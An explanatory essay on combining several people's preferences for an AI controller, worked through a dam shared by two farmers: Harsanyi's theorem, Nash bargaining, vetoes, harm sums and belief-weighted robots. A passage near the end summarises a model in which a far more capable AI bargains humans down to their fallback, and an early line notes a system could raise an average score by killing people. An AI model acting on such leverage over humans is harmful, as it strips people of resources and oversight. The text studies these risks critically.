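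Hibbard also counts anyone the system expects to die as a 0 in the average. Otherwise, the system could raise the average by killing people with low scores. On the 0-to-1 scale, a release gives Ana 0.76 and Ben 0.62, an average of 0.69. Killing Ben would raise the average to 0.76 if the dead were left out, but lowers it to 0.38 if he counts as a 0.

The membership has to change eventually, or the system would keep serving people who died long ago. Hibbard suggests that the current members decide by consensus who else counts. This would stop a company from adding a thousand copies of its program, but it would also let the members exclude a newcomer who deserved a place.

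### Harsanyi's theorem

We haven't yet seen any reason to add utilities rather than multiply them or combine them in some other way. When Harsanyi published *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* in 1955, many economists had given up on sums. The economist Abram Bergson had proposed that social welfare could be any function at all, chosen according to one's values. Harsanyi proved that three assumptions rule out almost all of these functions:

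- Each person's preferences between lotteries follow expected utility.
- The social ranking of lotteries, meaning the ranking by which we judge what is better overall, also follows expected utility.
- If everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, it ranks at least as high socially, and if somebody also likes it more, it ranks higher. (This is a version of the Pareto principle.)

It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves this with almost no mathematics. Adapted to the farmers, the proof starts by scaling each farmer's utilities from 0 to 1. Social utility is 0 when both get their worst outcome and 1 when both get their best. Let A be the social utility when Ana gets her best outcome and Ben his worst, and let B be the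 social utility when Ben gets his best and Ana her worst. We want to find S, the social utility of an outcome that gives Ana utility x and Ben utility y.

1. Suppose Ben gets his worst outcome whatever happens. Ana is indifferent between an outcome worth x and a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability x and otherwise the worst. Ben doesn't mind which she gets, so by the Pareto principle the two are socially equal. The gamble has a social utility of xA, so giving Ana x and Ben 0 is also worth xA.
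2. By the same reasoning, giving Ana 0 and Ben y is worth yB.
3. Now compare two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, heads gives Ana x and Ben y, and tails gives both of them 0. In the "apart" toss, heads gives Ana x and Ben 0, and tails gives Ana 0 and Ben y. Each farmer has the same chances in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are socially equal.
4. Social utility follows expected utility, so the "together" toss is worth S/2 and the "apart" toss is worth xA/2 + yB/2. Therefore S = xA + yB.

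*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which led others to publish various new proofs. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a social ranking that violates the Pareto principle only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. The theorem requires everyone to agree on the probabilities, as the farmers do about the weather.

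An objection based on equality would target the third step. When x and y are equal, the "together" toss always leaves the farmers equally well off, while the "apart" toss always leaves one worse off than the other. The Pareto principle still counts the two tosses as equally good, because each farmer's own prospects are the same in both. Someone who thinks that inequality is bad in itself, even when it makes nobody's prospects worse, should reject the principle for lotteries.

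The theorem doesn't determine the weights A and B. They add up to 1, because social utility is 1 when both farmers get their best outcome. Releasing is better if A is more than about 0.64, and holding is better if it is less. So two people can accept every assumption of the theorem and still disagree about the dam. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can always build the weights into the scales and write the result as a plain sum, but then choosing the units amounts to choosing the weights.

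Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, get equal weights by adding another assumption. If two people disagree about two lotteries, their preferences are equally strong on the 0-to-1 scale, and everyone else is indifferent, then the lotteries must be socially equal. This assumption implies that A and B are both 0.5, so holding is better.

Karni and Weymark acknowledge that using the 0-to-1 scale to compare people is a moral judgement. It treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if they don't. In 1938 the economist Lionel Robbins wrote that treating people this way rests on ethics, not scientific proof. A moral argument seems the right way to defend equal weights, which means that someone with different moral views can reject them without making a mathematical mistake.

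### The kidney lottery

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that the social ranking follows expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate his point with a hospital that has one kidney and two patients who need it equally. If getting the kidney is worth 1 and not getting it 0, giving it to one patient outright has a total expected utility of 1 + 0 = 1, and tossing a coin for it has a total of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. On Harsanyi's assumptions the two options are equally good, but most people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a fair chance.

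The philosopher John Broome replies that the description of the outcome should include the unfairness. If being passed over without a chance lowers a patient's utility by a further 0.1, then giving the kidney away outright totals 0.9, and the coin toss has the higher total. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this reply, but say it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether we can do so without contradiction. It could also make the assumption empty, because if we may add any feature of the procedure to the outcome, we can make almost any social ranking follow expected utility.

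Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to let people value chances for their own sake. If a 50% chance of a kidney has a utility of 0.6 for each patient, the coin toss has a total utility of 1.2. The planner still adds people's utilities, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify the addition, because it assumes that each person's preferences follow expected utility, and the patients' preferences no longer do.

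A measure of danger can show the difference without settling this dispute if it reports each person's risk separately. If the hospital gives the kidney to one patient outright, that patient is safe and the other is certain to die. If it tosses a coin, each has a 0.5 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 1 in both cases, so adding the two patients' risks hides the difference.

### What the numbers measure

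Sen raised a different objection, which the economist John Weymark later made precise. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi's theorem is about numbers derived from choices between lotteries. These numbers rank a person's outcomes correctly, but so would their squares or square roots. The theorem doesn't show that the numbers measure how well off she is.

Suppose one plan would give Ana and Ben well-being of 81 and 1, and another would give them 36 and 25. The first plan has more total well-being, 82 against 61. But suppose both farmers are cautious, and the utilities that fit their choices between lotteries are the square roots of their well-being. Then the first plan has a total utility of 9 + 1 = 10, and the second has 6 + 5 = 11. A utilitarian who adds up well-being would therefore choose the first plan, even though Harsanyi's sum, with equal weights, is higher for the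 second.

According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), Sen regarded Harsanyi's result as "primarily a representation theorem", which shows how to write down a social ranking but doesn't defend utilitarianism. Harsanyi replied that if we always choose policies by a weighted sum of people's utilities, we are utilitarians, and refusing to call the utilities "welfare" is only camouflage. Sen said that his own welfare numbers came from introspection, and he didn't think he had to connect them to anyone's choices.

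In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves argues that the dispute is mostly about words. She suggests that before the 1940s nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague term a precise meaning and then proved something about it, rather than confusing utility with some other quantity that the early utilitarians had in mind. She accepts the separate criticism that his theorem supports only a weighted sum of well-being.

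Greaves's defence works if we have no other way to measure gains in well-being. But many people think they can tell, without imagining any gambles, that an hour of severe pain is more than twice as bad as an hour of mild pain, so for them Sen's question is meaningful. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen overlooked a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had pointed out, but he isn't convinced that it rescues Harsanyi. It is safest to read the dam totals of 126 and 120 as one way of weighing the farmers' preferences, not as quantities of happiness.

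### When only rankings are available

If we know only how people rank the options, we have no utilities to add, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other way of combining the rankings is fully satisfactory. Suppose Ana ranks three plans for the dam 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, Ben ranks them 2, 3, 1, and an engineer ranks them 3, 1, 2. Two of the three prefer plan 1 to plan 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1, so majority voting ranks the plans in a circle. Arrow's theorem applies to every rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. If such a rule always respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, then one person is a dictator whose strict preferences always prevail. Arrow also rejected the most direct way to avoid this problem, which is to compare utilities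 between people. He wrote that such comparison "has no meaning", as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) reports. Harsanyi's sum avoids the problem by using these comparisons. The 0-to-1 scale avoids it by letting other options affect how two options compare, which is why a fire that neither action could cause changed the verdict on the dam.

### Adding harms instead of utilities

We can also add the harm to each person instead of their utilities, and this gives a different answer. Let Lᵢ be agent i's loss in a particular case, with a negative number for a gain. Then:

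sum of max(0, Lᵢ) ≥ max(0, sum of Lᵢ), because each max(0, Lᵢ) is at least Lᵢ and at least 0

In words, the total harm to individuals is never less than the harm to their total utility. A release, compared with a hold, does the following harm:

| | Wet (0.2) | Normal (0.5) | Dry (0.3) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to Ana | 70 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Harm to Ben | 0 | 10 | 40 | 17 |
| Sum of the two harms | 70 | 10 | 40 | 31 |
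| Harm to the summed utility | 70 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The figures of 31 and 14 differ because Ana gains more than Ben loses in normal and dry years. If she compensated him out of her gains, 14 would be a fair measure of their combined loss from the release. If she keeps her gains, Ben's losses remain, and 31 is the better measure. Both figures rest on the assumption that a unit of Ana's utility counts the same as a unit of Ben's.

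The danger to a group likewise differs from the dangers to its members. With both thresholds at 30, a release has a danger of −0.1 to Ana and +0.3 to Ben. For the two of them as a group, it depends on what we count as a bad outcome:

| Bad outcome for the group | Probability after a hold | Probability after a release | Danger of a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one farmer below 30 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
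| Both farmers below 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total utility below 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total utility below 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |

A group can also be in danger when none of its members is. If an action lowered both farmers from 60 to 45, neither would fall below 30, but their total would fall from 120 to 90, which is below 100. This might matter to a village that needs a certain total harvest to keep its mill open. The rows that count farmers below a threshold have the advantage of requiring only a threshold for each person, not a common scale.

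### The healthy passer-by

*Quantifying Harm* uses the case of Billy, whose organs could save five patients, to argue for adding harms instead of utilities. If being alive has a utility of 1 and being dead has a utility of 0, the total utility is 5 if Billy is killed and 1 if he is left alone, so adding utilities favours killing him.

Adding harms protects Billy only if the patients' default is death. Killing him then causes a harm of 1, and leaving him alone causes none. If their default is life, leaving him alone causes a harm of 5.

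The paper also suggests a penalty for harming an identifiable group too much. We list the groups in advance and add up the harm to everyone. If the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average in the whole population by more than β, we add a penalty of α to the total. For example, two policies might each do 1 unit of harm to 1,000 people in a city of 100,000. Under the first, the victims all live in one district of 10,000 people, so the average harm there is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the city. Under the second, the victims are scattered at random, so the average in every district is about 0.01. If the listed groups are the districts and β is 0.05, only the first policy incurs the penalty.

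The paper proposes that very small groups could count too, including single people, so that Billy is a group of one. Suppose the patients' default is life and the population is the six people involved:

| | Total harm | Average harm | Greatest excess in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Billy | 1 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Leave him alone | 5 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

With β at 0.5 and α at 5, killing Billy scores 6 and leaving him alone scores 5. Lower scores are better, so the hospital should leave him alone. But if his organs could save seven people, leaving him alone would score 7, and the hospital should kill him. A larger α would raise the number of people his organs would have to save before the hospital should kill him.

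The penalty also depends on who counts as the population. If we include the other residents of a town of 100,000, the average harm is close to 0 whatever the hospital does. Billy then stands out if the hospital kills him, and the patients stand out if it doesn't, so both options incur the penalty. Only the totals of 1 and 5 then matter, which implies that the hospital should kill him. Adding people whom neither option affects shouldn't make it acceptable to take someone's organs.

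The penalty also doesn't prevent the hospital from choosing its victim by lottery. If it drew one name from the whole town, each resident's expected harm would be only 1/100,000 and nobody would stand out, so the rule would favor the lottery over letting the patients die. The penalty captures why singling people out seems unfair, and it could give the right answer about the kidney, where both patients have the same claim. But it leaves out Billy's claim to his own organs, which a lottery would violate just as much.

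### Headaches and deaths

The Norcross puzzle about headaches also tests whether we can add harms. It concerns three events:

- **Death:** one person dies prematurely.
- **Headaches:** five million people have moderate headaches.
- **Risk:** five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

Norcross argues that most people think the death is worse than the headaches, the headaches are worse than the risk, and the risk is worse than the death. These judgements form a circle, so no way of giving each event a single number can match all three. If we add expected harms, the risk is equivalent to five deaths, and the order depends on how bad a headache is:

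| Harm of one headache, as a fraction of a death | Order, worst first |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000,000 | Headaches, risk, death |
| Between 1 in 5,000,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk, headaches, death |
| Less than 1 in 5,000,000 | Risk, death, headaches |

*Quantifying Harm* argues that there is no circle, because people give the risk less weight when it comes from driving than from a poisonous gas. But if we use the true probabilities, we still have to give up one of the three judgements.

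The paper also suggests that one death seems worse than any number of headaches because the death singles out one person. A large enough penalty for singling someone out can make the death count as worse than five million headaches. But a fixed penalty can't make it worse than any number of them, since each additional headache adds the same small harm. The penalty would have to grow with the number of headaches, or we would have to stop adding utilities.

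Harsanyi's Pareto principle gives a reason to accept the more surprising conclusion, that enough headaches are worse than a death. Suppose each of the five million people would rather drive to buy pills, at a one-in-a-million risk of death, than put up with the headache. If they have judged the risk correctly, driving is better for each of them, so by the Pareto principle it is better overall, even though about five of them will die. Five million headaches are therefore worse in total than about five deaths, and so worse than one.

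Someone who rejects this conclusion has to explain why closing the roads and leaving everyone with a headache would be better. But accepting it doesn't commit us to killing one person to cure the others, because each driver accepts a small risk to relieve her own headache, while a person chosen to die for the rest would get nothing in return.

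## Reconciling agents who will not accept a sum

On the farmers' original scales, holding the water beats releasing it by a total of 126 to 120. Ana has little reason to accept this result, because a release would be better for her and the total depends on a common unit she never agreed to. We could let each farmer veto any action that would harm them, instead of weighing Ana's losses against Ben's gains.

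### A veto for anyone who would be harmed

Suppose for now that an action harms a farmer if it gives them a lower expected utility than the baseline. If holding is the baseline, releasing lowers Ben's expected utility from 74 to 57, so he vetoes it. If releasing is the baseline, holding lowers Ana's from 63 to 52, so she vetoes that. In both cases the controller has to stick to the baseline, so the choice of baseline determines what it does.

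A veto has this effect whenever the baseline is efficient, meaning that any option better for somebody is worse for somebody else. If the baseline is inefficient, people can leave it without harming anyone. *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (Hargreaves Heap and Ismail, 2021) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the usual prediction is that both defect.

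In Hargreaves Heap and Ismail's version, the players start from a reference outcome and take turns. A player can switch actions, pass, or propose to stay at the current outcome, which takes effect once two players have proposed it. No player may propose staying at an outcome that is worse for another player than the reference outcome. Suppose the reference outcome is that both defect. Row switches to cooperating, which would leave her with 1 if the game stopped there. Column would like to stop there and get 4, but he may not propose it, so he switches to cooperating too. Both then propose to stay, and each gets 3.

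For games in which players are never indifferent between outcomes, Hargreaves Heap and Ismail prove that farsighted players who follow the rule reach an efficient outcome from any reference point. They also prove that every efficient outcome results from some reference point, because players who start at an efficient outcome stay there. So if the reference point is Row cooperating and Column defecting, Row gets only 1. The theorem doesn't cover whether the reference point is fair, and Hargreaves Heap and Ismail don't argue for any particular one.

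The veto resembles John Stuart Mill's harm principle but is stronger. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that preventing harm to others is the only good reason to force people to act against their will. His principle permits society to step in to prevent harm but doesn't oblige it to. Mill accepted that people who do well in a competitive examination gain at the expense of those who fail, and he didn't think the losers had a right to stop them.

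Mill also thought that people could dislike something without being harmed by it. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) applies this idea to changes from the status quo. A change passes if everyone in some group likes it at least as much as the status quo, at least one member likes it more, and it doesn't reduce the welfare of anyone outside the group. It can pass even if outsiders hate it. But if we counted every unsatisfied preference as a loss of welfare, outsiders could block any change they disliked, and Ben could veto Ana's good harvests out of spite. Spite is more dangerous under this condition than in a sum, where a large enough gain to Ana could outweigh it.

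### Private choices and private losses

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that letting people decide even matters that affect only their own homes can conflict with unanimity. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) states his theorem precisely. "Minimal liberalism" requires that at least two people each decide how society ranks one pair of alternatives, which might differ only in the colour of that person's wallpaper. With four or more alternatives, no ranking rule can satisfy minimal liberalism and always respect unanimous preferences.

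Suppose Ana and Ben can each have red or blue wallpaper. Each slightly prefers red in their own home, but cares much more that the other has blue.

1. If Ben has blue, Ana would rather have red. It is her wall, so red for her and blue for him ranks above blue for both.
2. If Ana has red, Ben would rather have red too. It is his wall, so red for both ranks above red for her and blue for him.
3. Both farmers prefer blue for both to red for both, so by unanimity it ranks higher.

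The three rankings form a cycle. The wallpaper case is a prisoner's dilemma in which choosing red is defecting, so the farmers can escape it by each agreeing to choose blue if the other does. This works only if they can hold each other to the deal, and we may not want people to be able to bargain away every right they have.

In *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference* (2017), the economists Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani start from a different liberal idea, that society should not penalize people after changes in their situation that don't affect others. LSE Business Review's *The contradiction of classical liberalism and libertarianism* (2017) gives an example. Society prefers a flat tax to a progressive one, and then you break your leg. This makes you worse off under either tax and affects nobody else. If you still prefer the flat tax, society shouldn't switch to the progressive one.

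*On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements* (Mariotti and Veneziani, 2013) considers a general version of this principle that covers private gains as well as losses. It proves that if a social ranking satisfies this version and always ranks a change that makes everyone better off as an improvement, one person must be a dictator.

*Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle* (Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani, 2014) restricts the principle to losses, and this version no longer requires a dictator. But if the ranking must also ignore who is who and favor any change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, the only ranking left is a strict form of Rawls's rule about the worst-off. It considers the next worst-off person only to break ties.

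The farmers' figures show why, if we treat their expected utilities as levels of welfare that we can compare:

1. Suppose society ranks a hold (Ana 52, Ben 74) above a release (Ana 63, Ben 57).
2. Ben now suffers private losses that leave him with 55 after a hold and 54 after a release. He still prefers a hold, so society may not switch to preferring a release.
3. The farmers now get 52 and 55 after a hold, and 54 and 63 after a release. If it doesn't matter who is who, the release is better for both the worse-off farmer and the better-off one, so society must prefer it.

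The second and third steps contradict each other, so society can't have ranked the hold higher. LSE Business Review concludes that classical liberals must either accept redistribution, including progressive taxation and the welfare state, or reconsider the central place of Mill's principle.

They could also reject this formalization of the principle. A broken leg is about equally bad for you under either tax, but Ben's private losses were 19 after a hold and only 3 after a release. He therefore has much less to gain from a hold than before. That is a good reason to reconsider the hold, and doing so would hardly punish him. If we limited the principle to losses that are the same under both options, adding utilities would satisfy it, because equal losses don't change the difference between two totals.

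### Nash's bargaining solution

Suppose an engineer suggests sharing the water (S). The controller would hold it as before, but in a dry year it would divide the reservoir between the farmers, leaving Ana with a utility of 50 and Ben with 45. In wet and normal years the farmers would get the same as after a hold. The expected utilities are:

- Ana: 0.2 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 61
- Ben: 0.2 × 80 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 45 = 69.5

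Sharing gives Ana almost as much as a release and Ben almost as much as a hold. Its total, 130.5, is the highest, and it also has the highest weighted sum if one of Ana's units counts for between 0.5 and 6.25 of Ben's. But the veto blocks sharing from either baseline, because Ben loses 4.5 compared with a hold and Ana loses 2 compared with a release.

A veto over danger would allow sharing. With both thresholds at 30, sharing never leaves either farmer below the threshold, so it can't endanger anyone, whatever the baseline. A hold endangers Ana compared with sharing, and a release endangers both farmers. If we want a veto, it therefore seems better to base it on a low threshold than on every loss, as long as the farmers don't set their own thresholds.

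Bargaining theory offers another way to reach a compromise. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Suppose that if the farmers can't agree, they will spend the season in court, and each will end up with an expected utility of 40. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over this point, provided that nobody does worse than at the disagreement point:

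(Ana's utility − 40) × (Ben's utility − 40)

| Option | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 12 | 34 | 408 |
| Release | 23 | 17 | 391 |
| Share | 21 | 29.5 | 619.5 |

Nash showed that only this rule satisfies four conditions, which Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, list as follows:

- **Pareto efficiency:** no other agreement is better for one party without being worse for another.
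- **Symmetry:** if the parties are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the zero or unit of someone's utility function doesn't change the agreement.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the agreement.

We can see how the conditions lead to the product by measuring each farmer's gain as a multiple of what that farmer would gain from sharing. Sharing then gives a total of 1 + 1 = 2, a hold gives 12/21 + 34/29.5 = 1.72, and a release gives 23/21 + 17/29.5 = 1.67. A lottery between options gives an average of their totals, so no option or lottery gives more than 2. If every pair of gains with a total of up to 2 were available, the farmers would be in identical positions, so by symmetry and efficiency each would gain 1, which is what sharing gives them. By the fourth condition,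 sharing is still the solution when the imagined options are removed, and by scale invariance it is also the solution in the original units.

Unlike the sum, the product needs no common unit. If we double all of Ana's utilities, including her 40, every product doubles and sharing still has the largest.

The disagreement point matters much more. If the farmers fall back on a hold when talks fail, Ben gets 74, and neither alternative offers him as much. If they fall back on a release, neither alternative offers Ana the 63 she gets from it. In either case, bargaining gives the same result as the veto, because only the fallback is acceptable to both. The farmers can compromise from (40, 40) only because both would lose something by failing to agree.

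Singh and colleagues mention a second argument for Nash's solution. If rational parties take turns making offers, their agreement approaches the one with the largest product as the loss from delay shrinks. Real negotiators often fall well short of that agreement because they anchor on the first offer or settle before exploring better deals.

### A rule based on each party's best case

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected Nash's fourth condition because, under Nash's rule, a party can end up worse off when the available agreements become more favourable to it. They proposed giving each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) mention this rule as an alternative to the product in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*.

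From (40, 40), Ana can gain at most 23, if the water is released, and Ben at most 34, if it is held. Sharing gives Ana 91% of her maximum gain and Ben 87% of his. To make the fractions equal, the controller could hold the water with a probability of about 9% and share it otherwise, which would give each farmer an expected 88%. If it can't use a lottery, sharing comes closest, since a hold gives Ana only 52% and a release gives Ben only 50%.

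The two rules diverge if we add an option that is excellent for Ana and nearly worthless to Ben, such as one that gives Ana 80 and Ben 41. Nash's rule still selects sharing, even if lotteries are possible. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, Ana's greatest possible gain rises from 23 to 40, so sharing gives her only about half of it. To give both agents the same fraction of their greatest possible gains, the controller would have to choose the new option with a probability of about 26%. Ana's expected utility would rise to 66 and Ben's would fall to 62.

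This gives Ana a reason to think up options that suit her extremely well. Some people will think she should get a larger share when she has better possibilities. But Ben could reasonably ask why a plan he would never have agreed to should leave him worse off, and for the dam Nash's rule seems the better of the two.

### Threats and unequal power

Each party can also improve its position by making the other's fallback worse. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100 units of money, utility equals money for both, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. The product x × (100 − x) is largest at x = 50, so they split the money equally. Now suppose Ana can credibly threaten to do 20 units of damage to Ben's pumps if talks fail, at no cost to herself. His fallback drops to −20, and her share x maximizes:

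x × (100 − x + 20)

This is largest at x = 60, so Ana gets 60 and Ben 40. She gains 10 units from her threat without carrying it out.

If she would lose c by carrying out the threat, her share is 50 + (20 − c)/2. A threat therefore increases a party's share if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than it would hurt the party making it. A threat can also fail if there is no suitable option to move to. At the dam, lowering Ben's fallback from 40 to 20 raises the product for sharing to 1,039.5, which is still well above the 851 for a release, so Ana gains nothing.

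In the division of money, Ben's 40 is 60 more than his fallback under the threat, so he has done well by the bargaining rule's measure. But it is 10 less than he would have got in a bargain free of threats. We could forbid fallbacks that depend on threats, but then we would have to say which ones do. Damaging pumps is clearly a threat, but to say whether Ana would be making one by refusing to sell Ben seed, we would first have to decide whether he had any claim to it.

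Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a model around a similar gap between what each party would have if they had never met and the disagreement point. Bargaining guarantees only the disagreement point, so a peaceful agreement that both sides accept can leave the weaker side worse off than if the other had never existed.

In the model, humans and a population of AI systems divide one unit of resources. The AI's independence θ is the fraction of its output that it could produce without human help, and x is the share of resources that would leave humans as well off as before AI existed. If the AI doesn't care about humans and a breakdown would cost it nothing, an agreement can leave both sides better off than they would be alone only if:

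θ < 1 − x

The condition is stricter if keeping humans productive takes more than x. Human help is worth only 1 − θ of the AI's output, so the AI won't give up more than that for it. If AI made the resources humans hold five times as productive, humans would need a fifth of the total to stay as well off as before. The AI would agree to give them a fifth only while it could produce less than 80% of its output alone. Even then, an AI with enough bargaining power would push humans down to their fallback, or to whatever keeps them productive if that is more.

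Once the AI needs no help at all, humans keep their old standard of living only if they can still impose large enough costs on the AI or if the AI cares about them. Let α be the weight it gives to human welfare, with 1 − α for its own goal. If humans can't impose costs, then:

α ≥ κx / (κx + b)

Here κ is the AI's output per unit of resources and b is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. With x at 0.2, the minimum weight is 0.76 if κ is 10 and 0.97 if κ is 100. These figures depend on the units, but in any fixed units the minimum weight approaches 1 as κ grows while the other quantities stay the same.

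Mohseni explicitly assumes that more capable AI will need people less and be harder for them to hurt. The model also fixes the total resources, so an AI that doesn't need humans loses whatever they keep. If the productivity of human-held resources rose as fast as the AI's, α could stay well below 1. And if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking what people live on, a breakdown would leave humans no worse off. The conclusion that humans lose out therefore depends mainly on the premise that an AI's goals would be insatiable. The point about the two baselines doesn't need that premise, and applies to any weak party in a bargain.

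### Bargaining with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to agree on probabilities, as everyone at the dam does about rain. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that if people differ enough in both their probabilities and their utilities, a group ranking that follows expected utility and respects unanimous preferences must match one member's ranking, if one exists at all.

An example in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what goes wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Ana is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Ben is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets a value of 20. If it instead gives Ana the whole cake when it is red and Ben the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so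 both prefer the second plan.

But if the owners agreed on the probability p that the cake is red, the plan would have a total expected utility of 30p + 30(1 − p) = 30 for any p, while cutting the cake in half would have a total of 40. Both owners want the plan only because they disagree about the facts, and at least one of them must be badly wrong.

A robot that maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. The cake's colour makes no difference to how much either owner would enjoy it. After seeing the colour, the robot would give Ana the whole cake only if her weight was at least 2/3, and Ben the whole cake only if her weight was at most 1/3, and no fixed weight meets both conditions.

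Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, work out what an efficient policy must do instead, where efficiency means that no other policy is better for one owner, by that owner's own beliefs, without being worse for the other by theirs. The machine should judge each owner's prospects by that owner's beliefs, and update the weights in proportion to how well each owner predicted what it observes:

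new weight ∝ old weight × probability the owner gave to what happened

Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, and Ana gives rain this week a probability of 0.9 while Ben gives it 0.3. If it rains, their new weights are proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which become 0.75 and 0.25 when rescaled to add up to 1. If it stays dry, the new weights are 0.125 and 0.875.

If the dam's controller used these weights for the season, and both farmers accepted the usual seasonal forecast, it would share the water after rain this week and hold it after a dry week. Holding the water leaves Ana below 30 in a dry year, while sharing it never does. A bad forecast about one week would therefore raise her probability of a ruinous season from 0 to 0.3.

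Desai and colleagues tested the rule with a simulated agent on a grid with two goals. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that moves failed a fifth of the time. In a world where moves always worked, the agent set off towards goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the ratio of the first owner's weight to the second's by 1/0.8, so after eight moves the ratio had grown by a factor of about 6, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so that owner's weight fell permanently to 0.

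An agent that gives someone no weight has no reason to avoid harming them. Desai and colleagues recognize that a losing party may want to abandon the arrangement, and in their simulations the losers' expectations fall sharply once the agent turns away from their goal. For decisions that could harm people, it seems safer to let predictions shift the weights only among options that keep everyone above their thresholds. The owners might lose some expected utility by their own estimates, but a mistaken forecast couldn't ruin them.

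The model also assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and no longer wants to change their own beliefs. But learning that someone else expects the opposite is often a good reason to reconsider. If Ana and Ben compared their evidence about the cake before instructing the robot, they might lose interest in the bet.

### Competing providers and simulated agreements

People might also get what they want from agents that don't share their aims by making the agents compete. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults several AI systems about treatments. Each system wants the patient to do well but also favours its sponsor's drugs. None has the doctor's utility function, but if one system's bias towards a drug is cancelled by the others' bias against it, the average of their utility functions is the doctor's.

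The main assumption generalizes this by requiring that some weighted sum of the providers' utility functions, with nonnegative weights, plus a constant, come close to the user's. Suppose the match is exact and the doctor is getting worse advice than she could. Then the weighted sum is also lower than it could be, so at least one provider would gain if she learned the best treatment. If that provider can teach her by changing how its system talks to her, the situation wasn't an equilibrium.

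Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result:

- If a perfectly aligned system could lead the user to her best action, she does as well in every equilibrium as she would with that system.
- If she reports her beliefs honestly and chooses somewhat noisily, she does nearly as well, provided that an aligned system could teach her roughly how good each action is.
- If she tests every system and then uses only the best one, she does nearly as well without either of those conditions on what she could learn.

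In each version, the providers commit in advance to how their systems will converse, and the main assumption about their utility functions still has to hold. That assumption fails if all the providers share a bias. For example, if every drug company gains when the doctor prescribes a drug instead of rest, no weighted average of their utility functions will remove the preference for drugs.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether combining models helps. They asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using one prompt, which stood in for a person's values, and then up to 100 rewordings of it. The best weighted combination of the reworded versions matched the original much better than any single one did. They found the same with film ratings and opinion polls. This supports the assumption, but models that differ only in the wording of their prompts are likely to make more independent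 errors than companies that all want to sell something. The theory also covers only the user's interests. If she is the dam's owner and wants electricity, competition will get her better advice on producing it, regardless of how that affects Ben.

Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems consider everyone a decision affects, by approximating the agreement those people would reach under fair conditions. They suggest Nash's product as one measure of how good an agreement is, with gains measured from what people would get without cooperating. Working out the ideal agreement every time would take too long, so a system would choose between methods that range from convening the people involved, through simulating their negotiation, to following a rule that earlier negotiations produced. It would pick the method with the highest value of:

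expected product of gains − cost of using the method

At the dam, if the system followed a standing rule to hold the water, the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point (40, 40) would be 408. If it simulated a negotiation and discovered sharing, the product would rise to 619.5. Simulating would therefore be better than following the rule unless its added drawbacks outweighed the gain of 211.5.

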